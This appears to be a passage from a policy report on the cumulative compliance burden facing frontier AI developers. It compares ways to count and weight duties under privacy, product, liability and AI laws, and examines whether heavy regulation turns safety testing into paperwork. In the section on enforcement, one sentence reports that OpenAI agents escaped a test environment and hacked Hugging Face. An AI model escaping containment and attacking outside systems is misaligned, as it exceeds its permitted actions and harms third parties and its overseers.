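| Asset growth | A third smaller | Yes |
| Employees relative to assets | Close to zero | Yes |
| Overheads | A fifth smaller | Only marginally |
| Sales growth | A tenth smaller | No |
| Productivity | About a third larger | No |

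Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that inconsistency hurts companies more than redundancy does. This fits the chat records example, but the evidence is more mixed than they suggest. In their draft, they describe all the effects as significantly weaker when agencies work together, but the effects on sales growth and productivity are not.

The test also can't cleanly separate redundancy from inconsistency. Agencies that write a rule together may merge two forms into one, which reduces both. And if the harm that remains under joint rules comes from redundancy, as the researchers assume, redundancy accounts for about four fifths of the effect on overheads. The results give better support to the advice in Kalmenovitz and colleagues, that governments should make agencies coordinate and write rules together, than to a ranking of the two problems.

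If inconsistency is the main problem, AI developers may face a smaller interaction cost than the number of laws suggests. The European Parliament's study found many overlaps between the AI Act and other laws but classed only three of its 28 comparisons as inconsistencies. This inference is tentative because the American data cover only federal agencies and end in 2019. They exclude disagreements between states and between American and European regulators, which are a large part of what a frontier developer has to deal with.

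Fragmentation can fall even as rules accumulate. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that it fell for most companies between 1995 and 2019, apart from a temporary rise around the 2008 financial crisis. A later study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, reports a sharp fall after Donald Trump took office in 2017. The total stock of federal rules grew for much of this time, so two parts of the cumulative burden moved in opposite directions.

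These studies measure economic outcomes such as output, profit and the entry of new firms, and none measures safety. Statistics Canada acknowledges that its estimates leave out the health, social and environmental effects of regulation. A developer that delays a model for three months to fix a dangerous fault loses as much in sales as one that spends that time rewriting the same report for different regulators.

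## Can data, product, liability and AI rules be put on one scale?

Statistics Canada and the Mercatus Center could use a single count because each studied one kind of text, the regulations of a national government. An AI developer's obligations come from privacy law, product law, court rulings and new statutes on frontier models. A common scale needs a unit that means the same thing for all these sources, and binding words, hours and dollars each work poorly for at least one of them.

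### Liability

Liability law scores close to zero in a count of binding words. Companies still respond to it because of expected damages, the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount.

Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $200 million lawsuit. Its expected damages are $2 million a year. A $300,000 fix that lowers the chance to 0.8 per cent for a year would reduce expected damages by $400,000, so the developer has a financial reason to make it even if no rule requires it.

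The 1 per cent chance is the weakest figure in this estimate because courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI models. Car insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of policies. If the real chance is 0.1 per cent, expected damages are $200,000, and cutting that chance by a fifth saves $40,000, much less than the fix costs.

Even a good estimate of expected damages would be awkward to add to a paperwork total. Damages compensate people for harm, and without the law those people would bear the cost themselves. A company can also reduce its expected damages by making its product safer. An index that adds damages to paperwork would therefore fall when a company fixed a dangerous fault, just as it would if the government repealed a rule.

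### Technical standards

Product laws often state a goal in a sentence and leave the engineering to technical standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists 41 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act alone. A separate draft standard covers attacks specific to AI, so a company that sells an AI agent may have to work with two sets of security standards.

Companies don't strictly have to follow these standards, but following them is usually the simplest way to show that a product meets the law. Counting every "shall" in the standards therefore overstates what the law requires, but leaving the standards out misses most of the compliance work.

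*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes how a team prepared one security monitoring product for the Act. Their compliance software recorded 1,775 links between the product's components, risks, safeguards, policies and objectives. One safeguard can address several risks, so the number of links isn't the number of duties. Still, nobody could have predicted from the Act's length how much checking would be involved.

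### Triggers and thresholds

GDPR duties depend on how a company uses personal data, while many duties in the AI laws depend on which models it releases. A developer that starts using old chats for advertising may need a new privacy assessment even if it releases no models that year. If it releases three models trained on the same data, it may need three model reports and only one privacy assessment. The number of duties in each law is therefore a poor measure of workload unless each duty is weighted by how often it arises.

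A law may not count toward the total at all if a model falls below its threshold. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a number its drafters meant to capture the most advanced models. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less training compute than that.

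SB 53 also counts the computing power used to modify a model after its first training run. This doesn't bring Anthropic's figure above the threshold, because the figure already includes that later training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there thinks Anthropic's strongest models probably did exceed the threshold.

If even one model was above the line, Anthropic is still a frontier developer. A company qualifies by training, or starting to train, a single such model, according to the definitions in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). It would then owe the company-wide duties, such as the safety framework. But it must publish a transparency report only for models above the line, and the law merely encourages it to report incidents involving smaller ones. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases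 would therefore have required neither a transparency report nor incident reports.

The EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, so a model can be above the EU's threshold and well below California's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Such forecasts rely on estimates of training compute, and Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. An outside researcher may therefore be unable to tell which laws cover a model, let alone how burdensome they are.

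### Enforcement

A duty also weighs more if breaking it is likely to be expensive. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, which is $80 million for a company with revenue of $2 billion. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If California caught half of all violations and European authorities caught one in 200, the expected fine would be at most $500,000 under SB 53 and $400,000 under the GDPR. The enforcement records for the AI laws are too short to estimate these chances.

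A reporting duty can exclude even a prominent AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A company may take weeks to prepare for incident reporting and never have an incident that qualifies.

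### Mapping requirements instead of counting words

Requirement mapping is the main alternative to a word count. A researcher lists everything each law requires a company to do, and records what triggers each duty, who receives the result and when it is due. The researcher then puts the duties in the rows of a table and the laws in the columns to see where two laws require the same work.

Gluck's chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with technology companies among its funders, compares SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It shows that wording is a poor guide to how much laws differ in practice. Developers must describe how they "approach" ten aspects of risk management in California and how they "handle" the same ten in New York, a difference that Gluck thinks may have no practical effect. The two laws also define a critical safety incident identically, but California usually allows 15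 days to report one and New York allows 72 hours. A program that compares vocabulary would treat the deadlines as another trivial difference, although the shorter one could force a company to pull engineers off a repair.

A map also records what a law leaves open. Neither state, for example, requires a particular test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis of SB 53 that developers must describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but there is no set standard for the descriptions, so a company could meet the same duty with ten pages or two hundred.

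The number of duties depends on how finely the researcher divides them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) starts with 11 requirements, splits them into 48 smaller ones and links those to 66 checks, so the same law can be counted as 11, 48 or 66 duties. If a researcher counted the AI Act by checks and the GDPR by broad requirements, the AI Act would look six times as heavy as it would if both were counted by broad requirements.

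Mapping also takes more judgement than counting words. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for how regulators could learn from the AI Act, points out that turning a legal duty into a test requires legal, technical and domain expertise, which is often spread across separate teams. If every company draws up its own map, the results will be hard to compare.

### The GAO's count of cybersecurity rules

The largest recent attempt to map overlapping duties in the United States concerns cybersecurity. Two members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) how far federal cybersecurity rules for private companies duplicate or contradict each other. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) identified 117 rules from 37 agencies and found that 80 of the rules contain reporting requirements that may be duplicative.

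The auditors worked in three stages:

1. They searched the online Code of Federal Regulations for ten terms, such as "cyber" and "information technology security", and used official reports and public comments to find more rules. They then kept the rules that place cybersecurity requirements on industry.
2. They checked whether each rule makes companies send a federal agency any of three things: reports of cybersecurity incidents; security plans or other technical information; or the results of reviews, audits or assessments. They didn't count documents that a company provides only on request.
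3. They treated rules with the same type of reporting as potentially duplicative or conflicting.

| Type of report | Rules that require it | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 48 | 27 |
| Plans or other technical information | 52 | 26 |
| Reviews, audits or assessments | 25 | 15 |

The three types add up to 125 requirements because some rules contain more than one. The other 37 rules contain none.

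The 80 rules are all the rules that require any of the three types of report. Each type has dozens of rules, so every rule was bound to match another. The auditors didn't check whether the same document would satisfy two agencies, or whether any company is subject to both rules in a matching pair.

Companies often aren't subject to every rule counted for their sector. The GAO lists seven rules that require security plans in the transport sector, including rules for ports, aircraft, pipelines and a high-speed railway in Texas. No ordinary transport company runs all of these. The financial sector has 15 rules on incident reporting from eight agencies, but some of those agencies supervise different kinds of institution, such as national banks and credit unions.

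What counts as one rule also varies. The auditors usually counted each part of the Code as one rule, but for electricity they listed security standards individually. This helps explain why the energy sector has 19 rules, of which only two require incident reports.

The GAO acknowledges most of this. It calls the requirements "potentially" duplicative, says that sorting them took judgement calls that others might not replicate exactly, and offers the results as a starting point. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, was less cautious, reporting that roughly 70 per cent of the rules contain "redundant" reporting requirements. The audit is good evidence that many agencies ask for similar kinds of information, but it doesn't show how much work companies repeat.

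### The Internet Security Alliance's count

The Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, used a different method and got a higher number. It used Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, to look for duplication among 304 federal regulations that contain the word "cybersecurity". It classed 232 of them, or 76 per cent, as "functionally duplicative" across at least two agencies.

One step in the process was to calculate Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. For example, the invented rules "A developer must report the breach to the agency within 72 hours" and "A developer must report the breach to the agency within 15 days" share nine of 13 distinct words, so their similarity is 69 per cent. The alliance describes its functional duplicates as at least 67 per cent similar. If it used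 Jaccard similarity for that cut-off, these two rules would count as duplicates despite their different deadlines.

The measure can also miss rules that mean the same thing. The alliance's own example of duplication pairs the Federal Trade Commission's "reasonably foreseeable risks" with the Securities and Exchange Commission's "material risks from threats". Those phrases share only one of their six different words (17 per cent), so the program must have relied on longer passages or on its next step, which grouped rules by function.

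The groups are very broad. "Security planning" has 144 rules and "compliance" has 68. Each group spans 17 agencies, so nearly any rule in either would share its function with a rule from another agency. Together they contain 212 rules, enough to account for most of the 232.

The two studies' similar results, 68 per cent (80 of 117) and 76 per cent (232 of 304), are mostly a coincidence, because the studies used different criteria. The GAO kept only rules with requirements for industry and looked for the same type of report. The alliance included every regulation containing a particular word and looked for similar text or purpose. Its list of reporting deadlines includes one that applies to federal agencies rather than companies.

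The alliance also wants fewer rules. The first recommendation in the Internet Security Alliance's *A Zero Cost Path to American Cybersecurity* (2025) is that the White House budget office remove duplicative cybersecurity regulations. The paper's most useful evidence for that argument may be the smaller finding that only three of 22 agencies accept documents prepared for another agency. This is closer to a measure of repeated work than the 76 per cent figure is, although the alliance doesn't explain how it checked.

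A third statistic changed units as it was repeated. An earlier GAO audit found that 49 to 79 per cent of the cybersecurity requirements that selected federal agencies placed on state governments had conflicting details. The Internet Security Alliance's *Advanced Tech Can Help Improve Cyber Regulations Now* gives the same range as the share of existing cybersecurity "resources" that redundancies take up. That is something like a share of budgets rather than a share of requirements, and it omits that the original figure was about state governments.

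### A worked example for one developer

A map of the rules avoids some of these problems if it starts with a single company. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in revenue, has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and releases two more such models in 2027. It runs a chatbot with 50 million European users, sells an app, and supplies no high-risk systems. It has a six-person safety team and separate privacy staff.

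The table lists its main duties under five laws in 2027. Each number is an assumption about how many hours a year the duty would take if no other law applied. A dash means the law has no comparable duty.

| Duty | GDPR | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how it manages severe risks | – | 400 | – | 400 | 400 |
| Describe each new model | – | 160 | – | 160 | 160 |
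| Report incidents | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Report risks from models it uses internally | – | – | – | 80 | 80 |
| Secure data or models | 2,000 | 2,000 | – | – | – |
| Attack its own models to find faults | – | 3,000 | – | – | – |
| Summarise its training content | – | 80 | – | – | – |
| Explain models to companies that build on them | – | 160 | – | – | – |
| Adopt a copyright policy | – | 100 | – | – | – |
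| Assess privacy risks | 600 | – | – | – | – |
| Justify and record its uses of data | 500 | – | – | – | – |
| Answer people's requests about their data | 5,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Register and name its owners | – | – | – | – | 20 |
| Protect whistleblowers | – | – | – | 100 | – |
| **Total hours** | **8,400** | **6,000** | **300** | **840** | **760** |

Some of the assumptions come from earlier estimates. Each model description takes two weeks, as in the invented four-file case, and each of five privacy assessments takes the 120 hours that California's economists assumed. The 5,000 hours for data requests are based on one European user in 5,000 making a request and each request taking half an hour. The remaining numbers are round guesses, which a real company would replace with figures from its own records.

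#### Duties, duplicates and conflicts

The raw total is 24 duties and 16,300 hours, about eight full-time jobs.

Counting each row as one duty, which is roughly how the GAO sorted its rules, reduces the 24 duties to 14. By this method, 15 of the 24 are potentially duplicative because another law has a duty of the same type. But a report of stolen personal data doesn't satisfy a regulator who wants to know about a security hole in an app.

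A stricter approach merges duties only if nearly the same document would satisfy both laws. Four pairs in this table qualify, all between SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which leaves 20 duties. The company could also reuse some of its evidence for the EU's AI Office, so the best count is probably between 14 and 20.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common state standard wherever they operate, which supports merging the state duties. The only clear inconsistency in the four pairs is the incident deadline, which the company can resolve by always reporting within New York's 72-hour limit. None of the 24 duties requires the company to break another. A conflict could arise once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, if the company must keep logs that a user wants deleted.

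Merging the four pairs removes a sixth of the duties but saves at most 740 hours, less than 5 per cent of the total. Merging every row would save 3,800 hours, but more than half of that saving depends on the assumption that the work to protect users' data also protects the models. Anyone who wants to advertise large savings from harmonisation has a reason to make that assumption, and if it's wrong, the company has weaker security.

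#### Which law is the heaviest?

The next table adds liability, using the 1 per cent chance of a $200 million loss, and prices each hour at $100. The safety team's column covers the framework, model descriptions, incident reports, internal risk reports and explanations for other companies. It leaves out testing because testing is safety work.

| Law | Duties | Hours | Safety team's paperwork hours | Cost of hours plus expected damages | Largest fine |
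|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 5 | 8,400 | 0 | $840,000 | $80 million |
| AI Act | 8 | 6,000 | 820 | $600,000 | $60 million |
| SB 53 | 5 | 840 | 740 | $84,000 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 5 | 760 | 740 | $76,000 | $3 million per repeat violation |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 1 | 300 | 0 | $30,000 | $50 million |
| Product liability | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2 million | None |

The AI Act imposes the most duties, the GDPR takes the most hours and has the highest maximum fine, and product liability has the highest expected cost. Liability drops to third on expected cost if the chance of losing the lawsuit is 0.1 per cent. The Cyber Resilience Act is near the bottom on most measures, but its maximum fine is 50 times SB 53's limit for a single violation.

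The GDPR's rank depends mostly on the assumed number of user requests. At one request per 50,000 users, its hours would fall from 8,400 to 3,900 and the AI Act would become the heaviest law by hours. The AI Act's total is just as sensitive to whether it counts gross or net hours. If the company would have tested and secured its models anyway, the Act adds only 1,000 hours, not much more than SB 53.

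The safety team's column matters most for whether rules crowd out safety work. Six people working full time have about 12,500 hours a year, and paperwork takes 2,300 of them, or 18 per cent. Merging the state duties would cut the team's paperwork by almost a third, to 1,560 hours, although the reduction looks negligible in the company's total.

Similarly, if the company had never trained a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, none of the ten state duties would apply. Its total hours would fall by only a tenth, but the safety team's paperwork would fall by nearly two thirds.

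Counting staff hours still misses some burdens. New York, for example, charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running its programme, and paying that charge takes almost no staff time.

### Does anybody publish such an index?

No published index appears to combine data, product, liability and AI rules into one measure of burden for AI developers. The AGORA database, which includes the entry *California SB 53 September 2025*, catalogues and summarises AI laws. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) maps requirements under the AI Act, the GDPR and other European rules, but doesn't score how burdensome they are.

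*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt at a common scale. It scores AI policies on how strongly each emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Experts helped design the scoring rules, and the researchers checked them with text analysis. A legislator can use the scores to see whether a bill is mostly about consumer protection or export controls. The tool doesn't estimate what a bill would cost a company, and a bill could score highly on safety whether it required a one-page document or a year of testing.

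Carvão and colleagues publish their scoring rules and weights so that users can reject them, and a burden index should do the same. They also warn that scores from commercial language models vary with the prompt and the model and contain value judgements that users rarely see. The same warning applies to a model that estimates burden.

### One number or several?

A single number is reasonable for narrow purposes. A company can track the hours it spends on reports from year to year, and a government can check whether merging two forms reduced that time. Governments that want to cap regulation, as Jones and McLaughlin recommend, also need a single number. But a cap on hours would not limit bans, and a cap on the number of duties would reward officials for combining two short forms into one long one.

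Adding up the burden of all the laws requires deciding how many hours of paperwork equal a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit. The data can't determine that, and in the example, which law ranks first depends on the choice. It is better to give a profile of each company, listing the number of distinct duties, the inconsistencies between them, total hours, the safety team's paperwork hours, and expected damages and fines with a range for each. A profile makes it easier for advocates to quote only the line that suits them, but readers can still see the other lines.

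A profile can sometimes show, without any weights, that the burden rises. The new Illinois law is an example. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it as based on the Californian and New York laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For the invented developer, the Illinois law would add at least three duties to the raw count in 2027, but perhaps no distinct ones. Adapting existing documents would take a few hours. In 2028 the law's audit requirement would add a new duty. Some lines of the profile would rise and none would fall, so the total burden would rise whatever weights were used.

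Other changes would not give a clear answer. Suppose Congress created a federal licence to replace the four duties that SB 53 and the RAISE Act share, and the licence took the company's safety team 2,000 hours a year. The company would have seven fewer duties and no mismatched deadlines, but its safety team would spend 520 more hours a year on paperwork than it does with separate state filings, or 1,260 more than if it had merged those filings.

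## Why might a heavy burden turn safety work into paperwork, and why might it not?

An extra 520 hours of paperwork reduces testing only if the safety team takes those hours from its tests. Economists, sociologists and safety scientists have described how this could happen, and how the tests themselves could become a formality. Rules could also increase safety work by leading companies to fund safety staff and give them the power to delay a release. Most of these arguments are theories about other kinds of workplace, and the evidence from AI companies is mainly what their staff told researchers.

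### Checked and unchecked tasks

A regulator can easily see whether a company filed its model report on time, but not how hard the company's testers tried to break the model. Managers who worry about penalties therefore have a stronger reason to finish the report than to pay for another week of tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this problem for employers and workers. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the other.

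If the employer can measure the first task perfectly, the best reward for an extra hour of it is:

Best reward = value of that hour − (value of an hour on the unmeasured task × hours the unmeasured task loses)

Suppose an extra hour of documentation is worth $100 and an extra hour of testing is worth $300. If each hour of documentation takes half an hour from testing, the best reward for an hour of documentation is 100 − (300 × 0.5) = −$50, so the employer should discourage documentation even though it is useful. But the two tasks may help each other. If each hour of documentation leads to 0.2 more hours of testing, the best reward rises to 100 + (300 × 0.2) = $160, which is more than the documentation is worth by itself.

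Both cases are plausible for an AI developer. A team may notice a test it forgot to run when it first writes down a model's known risks, but it is unlikely to notice anything new when it copies the same description onto a fourth form.

A single checked task is enough to divert effort, so the theory doesn't depend on the number of rules. More rules make the problem worse if each adds another checked task that competes for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer who can't reward a task directly can encourage it by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. A regulator that can't judge the quality of tests might therefore get better tests by asking for fewer reports.

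Companies can also reduce the problem themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could hire a compliance officer to write the reports, but the officer might have to keep interrupting the testers to get the information the reports need.

### Structures that signal compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act. *Organizations and Law*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's notes on this research, explains that the law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant and how to measure it. Many created structures that looked like compliance but did little to change how they treated people.

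*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies this theory to AI policy. It also draws on Ari Waldman's research on privacy law, which describes how regulators come to accept a company's structures and rituals as evidence that it complies. Companies can then influence the standard regulators judge them by.

California's SB 53 allows safety work to become paperwork because it sets no standard for how developers describe their risk management. One company's engineers might use its safety framework to decide whether to release a model, while another company's lawyers might write a similar framework that no engineer reads. Officials who read only the frameworks might not be able to tell which company uses its framework.

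Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. An AI vendor chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much it does to prevent harm. It must reach a minimum level of openness to win customers. Going beyond that costs money and makes it easier for others to find evidence against the vendor, so it stops at the minimum. Its effort to prevent harm is:

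Mitigation = (penalty ÷ cost of mitigation) × exposure to enforcement

Exposure depends largely on how likely somebody is to find usable evidence. Customers can look for it, but have less reason to if they can't easily switch to another vendor. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. When switching is expensive and nobody audits the vendor independently, the vendor reduces that chance only to 37 per cent. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, so the numbers don't show how large the problem is in practice. The vendor in the model neglects safety because outsiders can't check its work, and it would do so regardless of how many rules applied.

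Companies also fall short of voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53 per cent overall and 17 per cent for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The scores cover only what companies disclosed, so a company with good but undisclosed security could have scored badly. Still, a gap between promises and visible practice can arise without a heavy burden of rules.

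Frimpong (2026) gives more weight to the amount of regulation in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, arguing that companies respond to new rules by adding committees, policies and compliance roles, which can spread authority so widely that nobody can act quickly. An AI lending system, for example, may involve technology, compliance, legal, data and operations teams. If all of them must agree before anyone can switch off a faulty model, each new team slows the company's response. Frimpong doesn't test this hypothesis.

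### Who feels responsible for the risk

*Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) argues that detailed external rules can weaken a company's sense of responsibility for its own risks. Hale and Borys are safety researchers, and Adams worked for the free-market Mercatus Center, which supported the paper. The paper cites studies in which companies regarded imposed rules as "not invented here" and followed their wording but not their purpose. Small companies sometimes waited for an inspector, asked what to do, and did exactly that.

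An AI startup could behave the same way if a regulator gave it a list of 20 tests. It might run all 20 and check for nothing else, even if its product had a fault that the regulator had not anticipated.

Some evidence suggests that how AI staff respond to a rule depends on what they think it is for. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which practitioners took documentation seriously when they saw it as a way to understand and improve their own system, but treated it as a performance when they saw it as something for outsiders to verify. They rated technical documentation, data governance and risk management as high-effort and low-impact, but rated transparency and human oversight much better. The low impact rating for risk management is worrying, although one workshop can't show how common this view is.

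The kind of rule also matters. *Safety regulation* by Hale, Borys and Adams, a shorter version of the argument, distinguishes between rules that set a goal, rules that require a company to assess and manage its risks, and rules that prescribe exact actions. The last kind leaves companies the least to decide. Such rules also multiply, because each covers few situations and lawmakers tend to add another after an accident the existing rules didn't cover.

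The American frontier laws let companies write their own safety procedures, which should give developers a stronger sense of responsibility than a detailed checklist would. But the laws also let developers define what counts as compliance, the freedom that worried Edelman. Replacing a vague duty with a long list of required tests may reduce symbolic compliance but also weaken developers' sense of responsibility.

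Hale and colleagues also describe an effect of accumulation itself. A warning about a minor risk may be useful alone, but it can distract people from more serious warnings. Similarly, a release committee with a 300-page risk file could miss the one finding that should have stopped the release.

However, they note in their own review that the number of rules may matter less than how officials apply them. In a study of American homebuilders, companies were more motivated to comply when officials helped them reach a goal than when officials relied on formality and threats. Small businesses also tend to prefer concrete rules because they lack specialists to interpret general ones.

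### How safety clutter builds up

Companies also create unnecessary work for themselves. Safety scientists use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. It builds up in three ways, which could look like this at an AI developer:

- Duplication: the team enters the same risk in two registers because two departments each want their own.
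- Generalisation: the company extends a check beyond the cases that need it, such as by requiring a biological weapons assessment for a model that only transcribes speech.
- Over-specification: a procedure is more detailed than the risk justifies, so a tester needs three signatures to reword a question in a test.

Clutter grows because adding a procedure is easier than removing one. After an incident, a manager can add a review in an afternoon and appear responsible. Anyone who wants to remove it has to argue that it is useless and risk blame if something later goes wrong. A company may therefore keep the procedures it built around a law even after the law is repealed.

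Pointless paperwork takes time from useful work and can also make people cynical. A tester who has filled in nine such forms may not take the tenth seriously, even if it includes a good question.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, explain why companies keep doing such work. "Safety work" is what an organisation does to manage safety, while the "safety of work" is whether it actually prevents injuries. The safety of work is extremely hard to demonstrate, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. For example, an AI developer can show that it ran 400 tests more easily than it can prove that they prevented a disaster. Rae and Provan think this evidence has a use, since an organisation that couldn't convince others it was doing enough might not be able to operate.

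### How rules can increase safety work

#### Money and staff

Box-checking may come more from too few staff than from too many rules. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, safety, privacy and transparency of AI products. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams and short deadlines that left time only for superficial tests. Many feared their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise and blamed the lack of resources.

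Regulation is one of the main arguments these staff use to get more resources. They tell managers that the company needs the work to operate in a regulated market. Companies have sometimes created policies and hired staff because they expected a law, before enforcement began. The law also seems to influence which problems get attention. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared concerns, and Deng and colleagues link this to existing privacy laws.

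Requiring safety work doesn't always lead companies to fund it. Studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Startups had even more difficulty because they were struggling to survive.

This is the broadest evidence on both sides of the argument, but most of the studies rely on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. Few cover generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research at frontier developers, whose pace and pressures may differ. Five of the nine authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI products and must comply with many of these rules.

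#### Authority inside the company

A legal duty can strengthen a safety team even if the team's budget stays the same. When a team leader asks for two more weeks of tests, managers can weigh the request against the launch date. But if the law requires the tests, refusing could put the whole company at risk. Deng and colleagues find that citing a legal duty works especially well in companies whose legal and compliance departments already have influence.

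Frimpong expects regulation to weaken authority instead. Both effects are possible, depending on how the company responds. A new rule may increase control if the company lets one person stop a release and gives that person access to the test results. If the company responds to five laws by creating five committees that can only advise, it may have more meetings and less control.

#### Deterrence

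Rules can also make it more expensive to neglect safety, and some do this better than others. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the chance of harm falls from 37 to 27 per cent when customers can switch vendors more easily. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero, though only because of the numbers used in the example. Incident reporting also helps, because it gives the regulator evidence that the vendor doesn't control. Liability for actual harm works even when inspections are weak.

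All of these measures except easier switching would increase the vendor's burden, but they would also make it harder to substitute documents for safety. By contrast, another self-assessment form would add paperwork without changing the vendor's incentives much. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that without enforceable standards or independent oversight, a company's promise to watermark AI-generated content may signal safety but achieve little. On this view, stricter rules are the remedy for symbolic compliance.

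Hale and colleagues cite an argument that some companies decide whether to comply by comparing the cost with the likely penalty. A larger set of rules costs more to follow, so these companies may ignore some of them. This is less likely if penalties and inspections increase along with the rules.

#### Using the same evidence more than once

Hale and colleagues point out that if a company already complies with a new rule, the only initial burden is the time it takes to find that out. Similarly, a developer that has tested its model for one regulator may only have to adapt the report for the next.

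Overlap can make a thorough test easier to justify. If a test takes 100 hours and provides evidence for one law, a manager may look for a quicker way to comply. If it provides evidence for four laws, it works out to 25 hours per law. Rules can also help a company that falls short of them, because the review that reveals the gap may lead the company to improve how it works. PerceptIn's scenario planning for its self-driving vehicles may be an example.

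### An illustration with 100 hours

A small model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. A safety team has 100 hours before a release and would spend all of them on tests if there were no rules. Ten rules each require a file that takes six hours to write from scratch.

If the team writes every file separately, paperwork takes 60 hours and leaves 40 for testing. Now suppose it can reuse 60 per cent of the work from the first file in each of the others. The first file still takes six hours, but each of the other nine takes only 2.4:

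Paperwork = 6 + (9 × 2.4) = 27.6 hours

The team then has 72.4 hours for testing. Reuse helps a lot, but testing is still below 100 hours because the budget hasn't changed. The table also includes a case where the budget grows with each rule.

| Situation | Staff hours | Paperwork | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ten rules, no reuse | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Ten rules, 60 per cent reuse | 100 | 27.6 | 72.4 |
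| No reuse, 4 extra hours per rule | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| 60 per cent reuse, 4 extra hours per rule | 140 | 27.6 | 112.4 |
| No reuse, 8 extra hours per rule | 180 | 60 | 120 |

Testing increases when the rules bring in more hours than they use. Each rule has to bring in more than six extra hours if there is no reuse, but an average of just under three is enough with reuse.

A rule's effect also depends on whether it comes first. With 60 per cent reuse and four extra hours per rule, the first rule reduces testing to 98 hours, because the team has nothing to reuse yet. Each later rule adds four hours and takes up only 2.4, so testing passes 100 hours at the third rule and keeps rising, and a study of the company after one rule would reach the opposite conclusion from a study after ten.

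Inconsistent rules would have the reverse effect. Suppose the team can't reuse anything and also needs half an hour to reconcile each pair of rules. Ten rules make 45 pairs, so reconciling them adds 22.5 hours. Together with the original 100 hours, this leaves only 17.5 hours for testing, and each new rule takes more time than the one before.

The result also depends on whom the company hires. The table assumes that new staff can both write files and test models. If the 40 extra hours come from compliance officers who can't test, those officers can take over all 27.6 hours of paperwork in the case with reuse. Testing then returns to 100 hours but can't go any higher.

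The starting point may be the most important assumption. Without any rules, a company racing to release might move its testers to product work for 70 of their 100 hours, leaving only 30 for testing. If the ten rules forced the company to return the testers to safety work, the 40 hours of testing in the worst case without conflicts would be an improvement.

In the model, every hour of testing is equally useful and every hour of paperwork is useless. In practice, 10 hours spent on a new kind of attack may reveal more than 50 hours of familiar tests would, and writing a good report may reveal a gap.

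### How to recognise box-checking

Copied text is the easiest sign for an outsider to find, because some filings are public. But the same text in two filings about one model may only mean that the company saved time by reusing its evidence. Identical risk descriptions for two models with different abilities are more suspicious, as is a report that describes a feature the company has removed.

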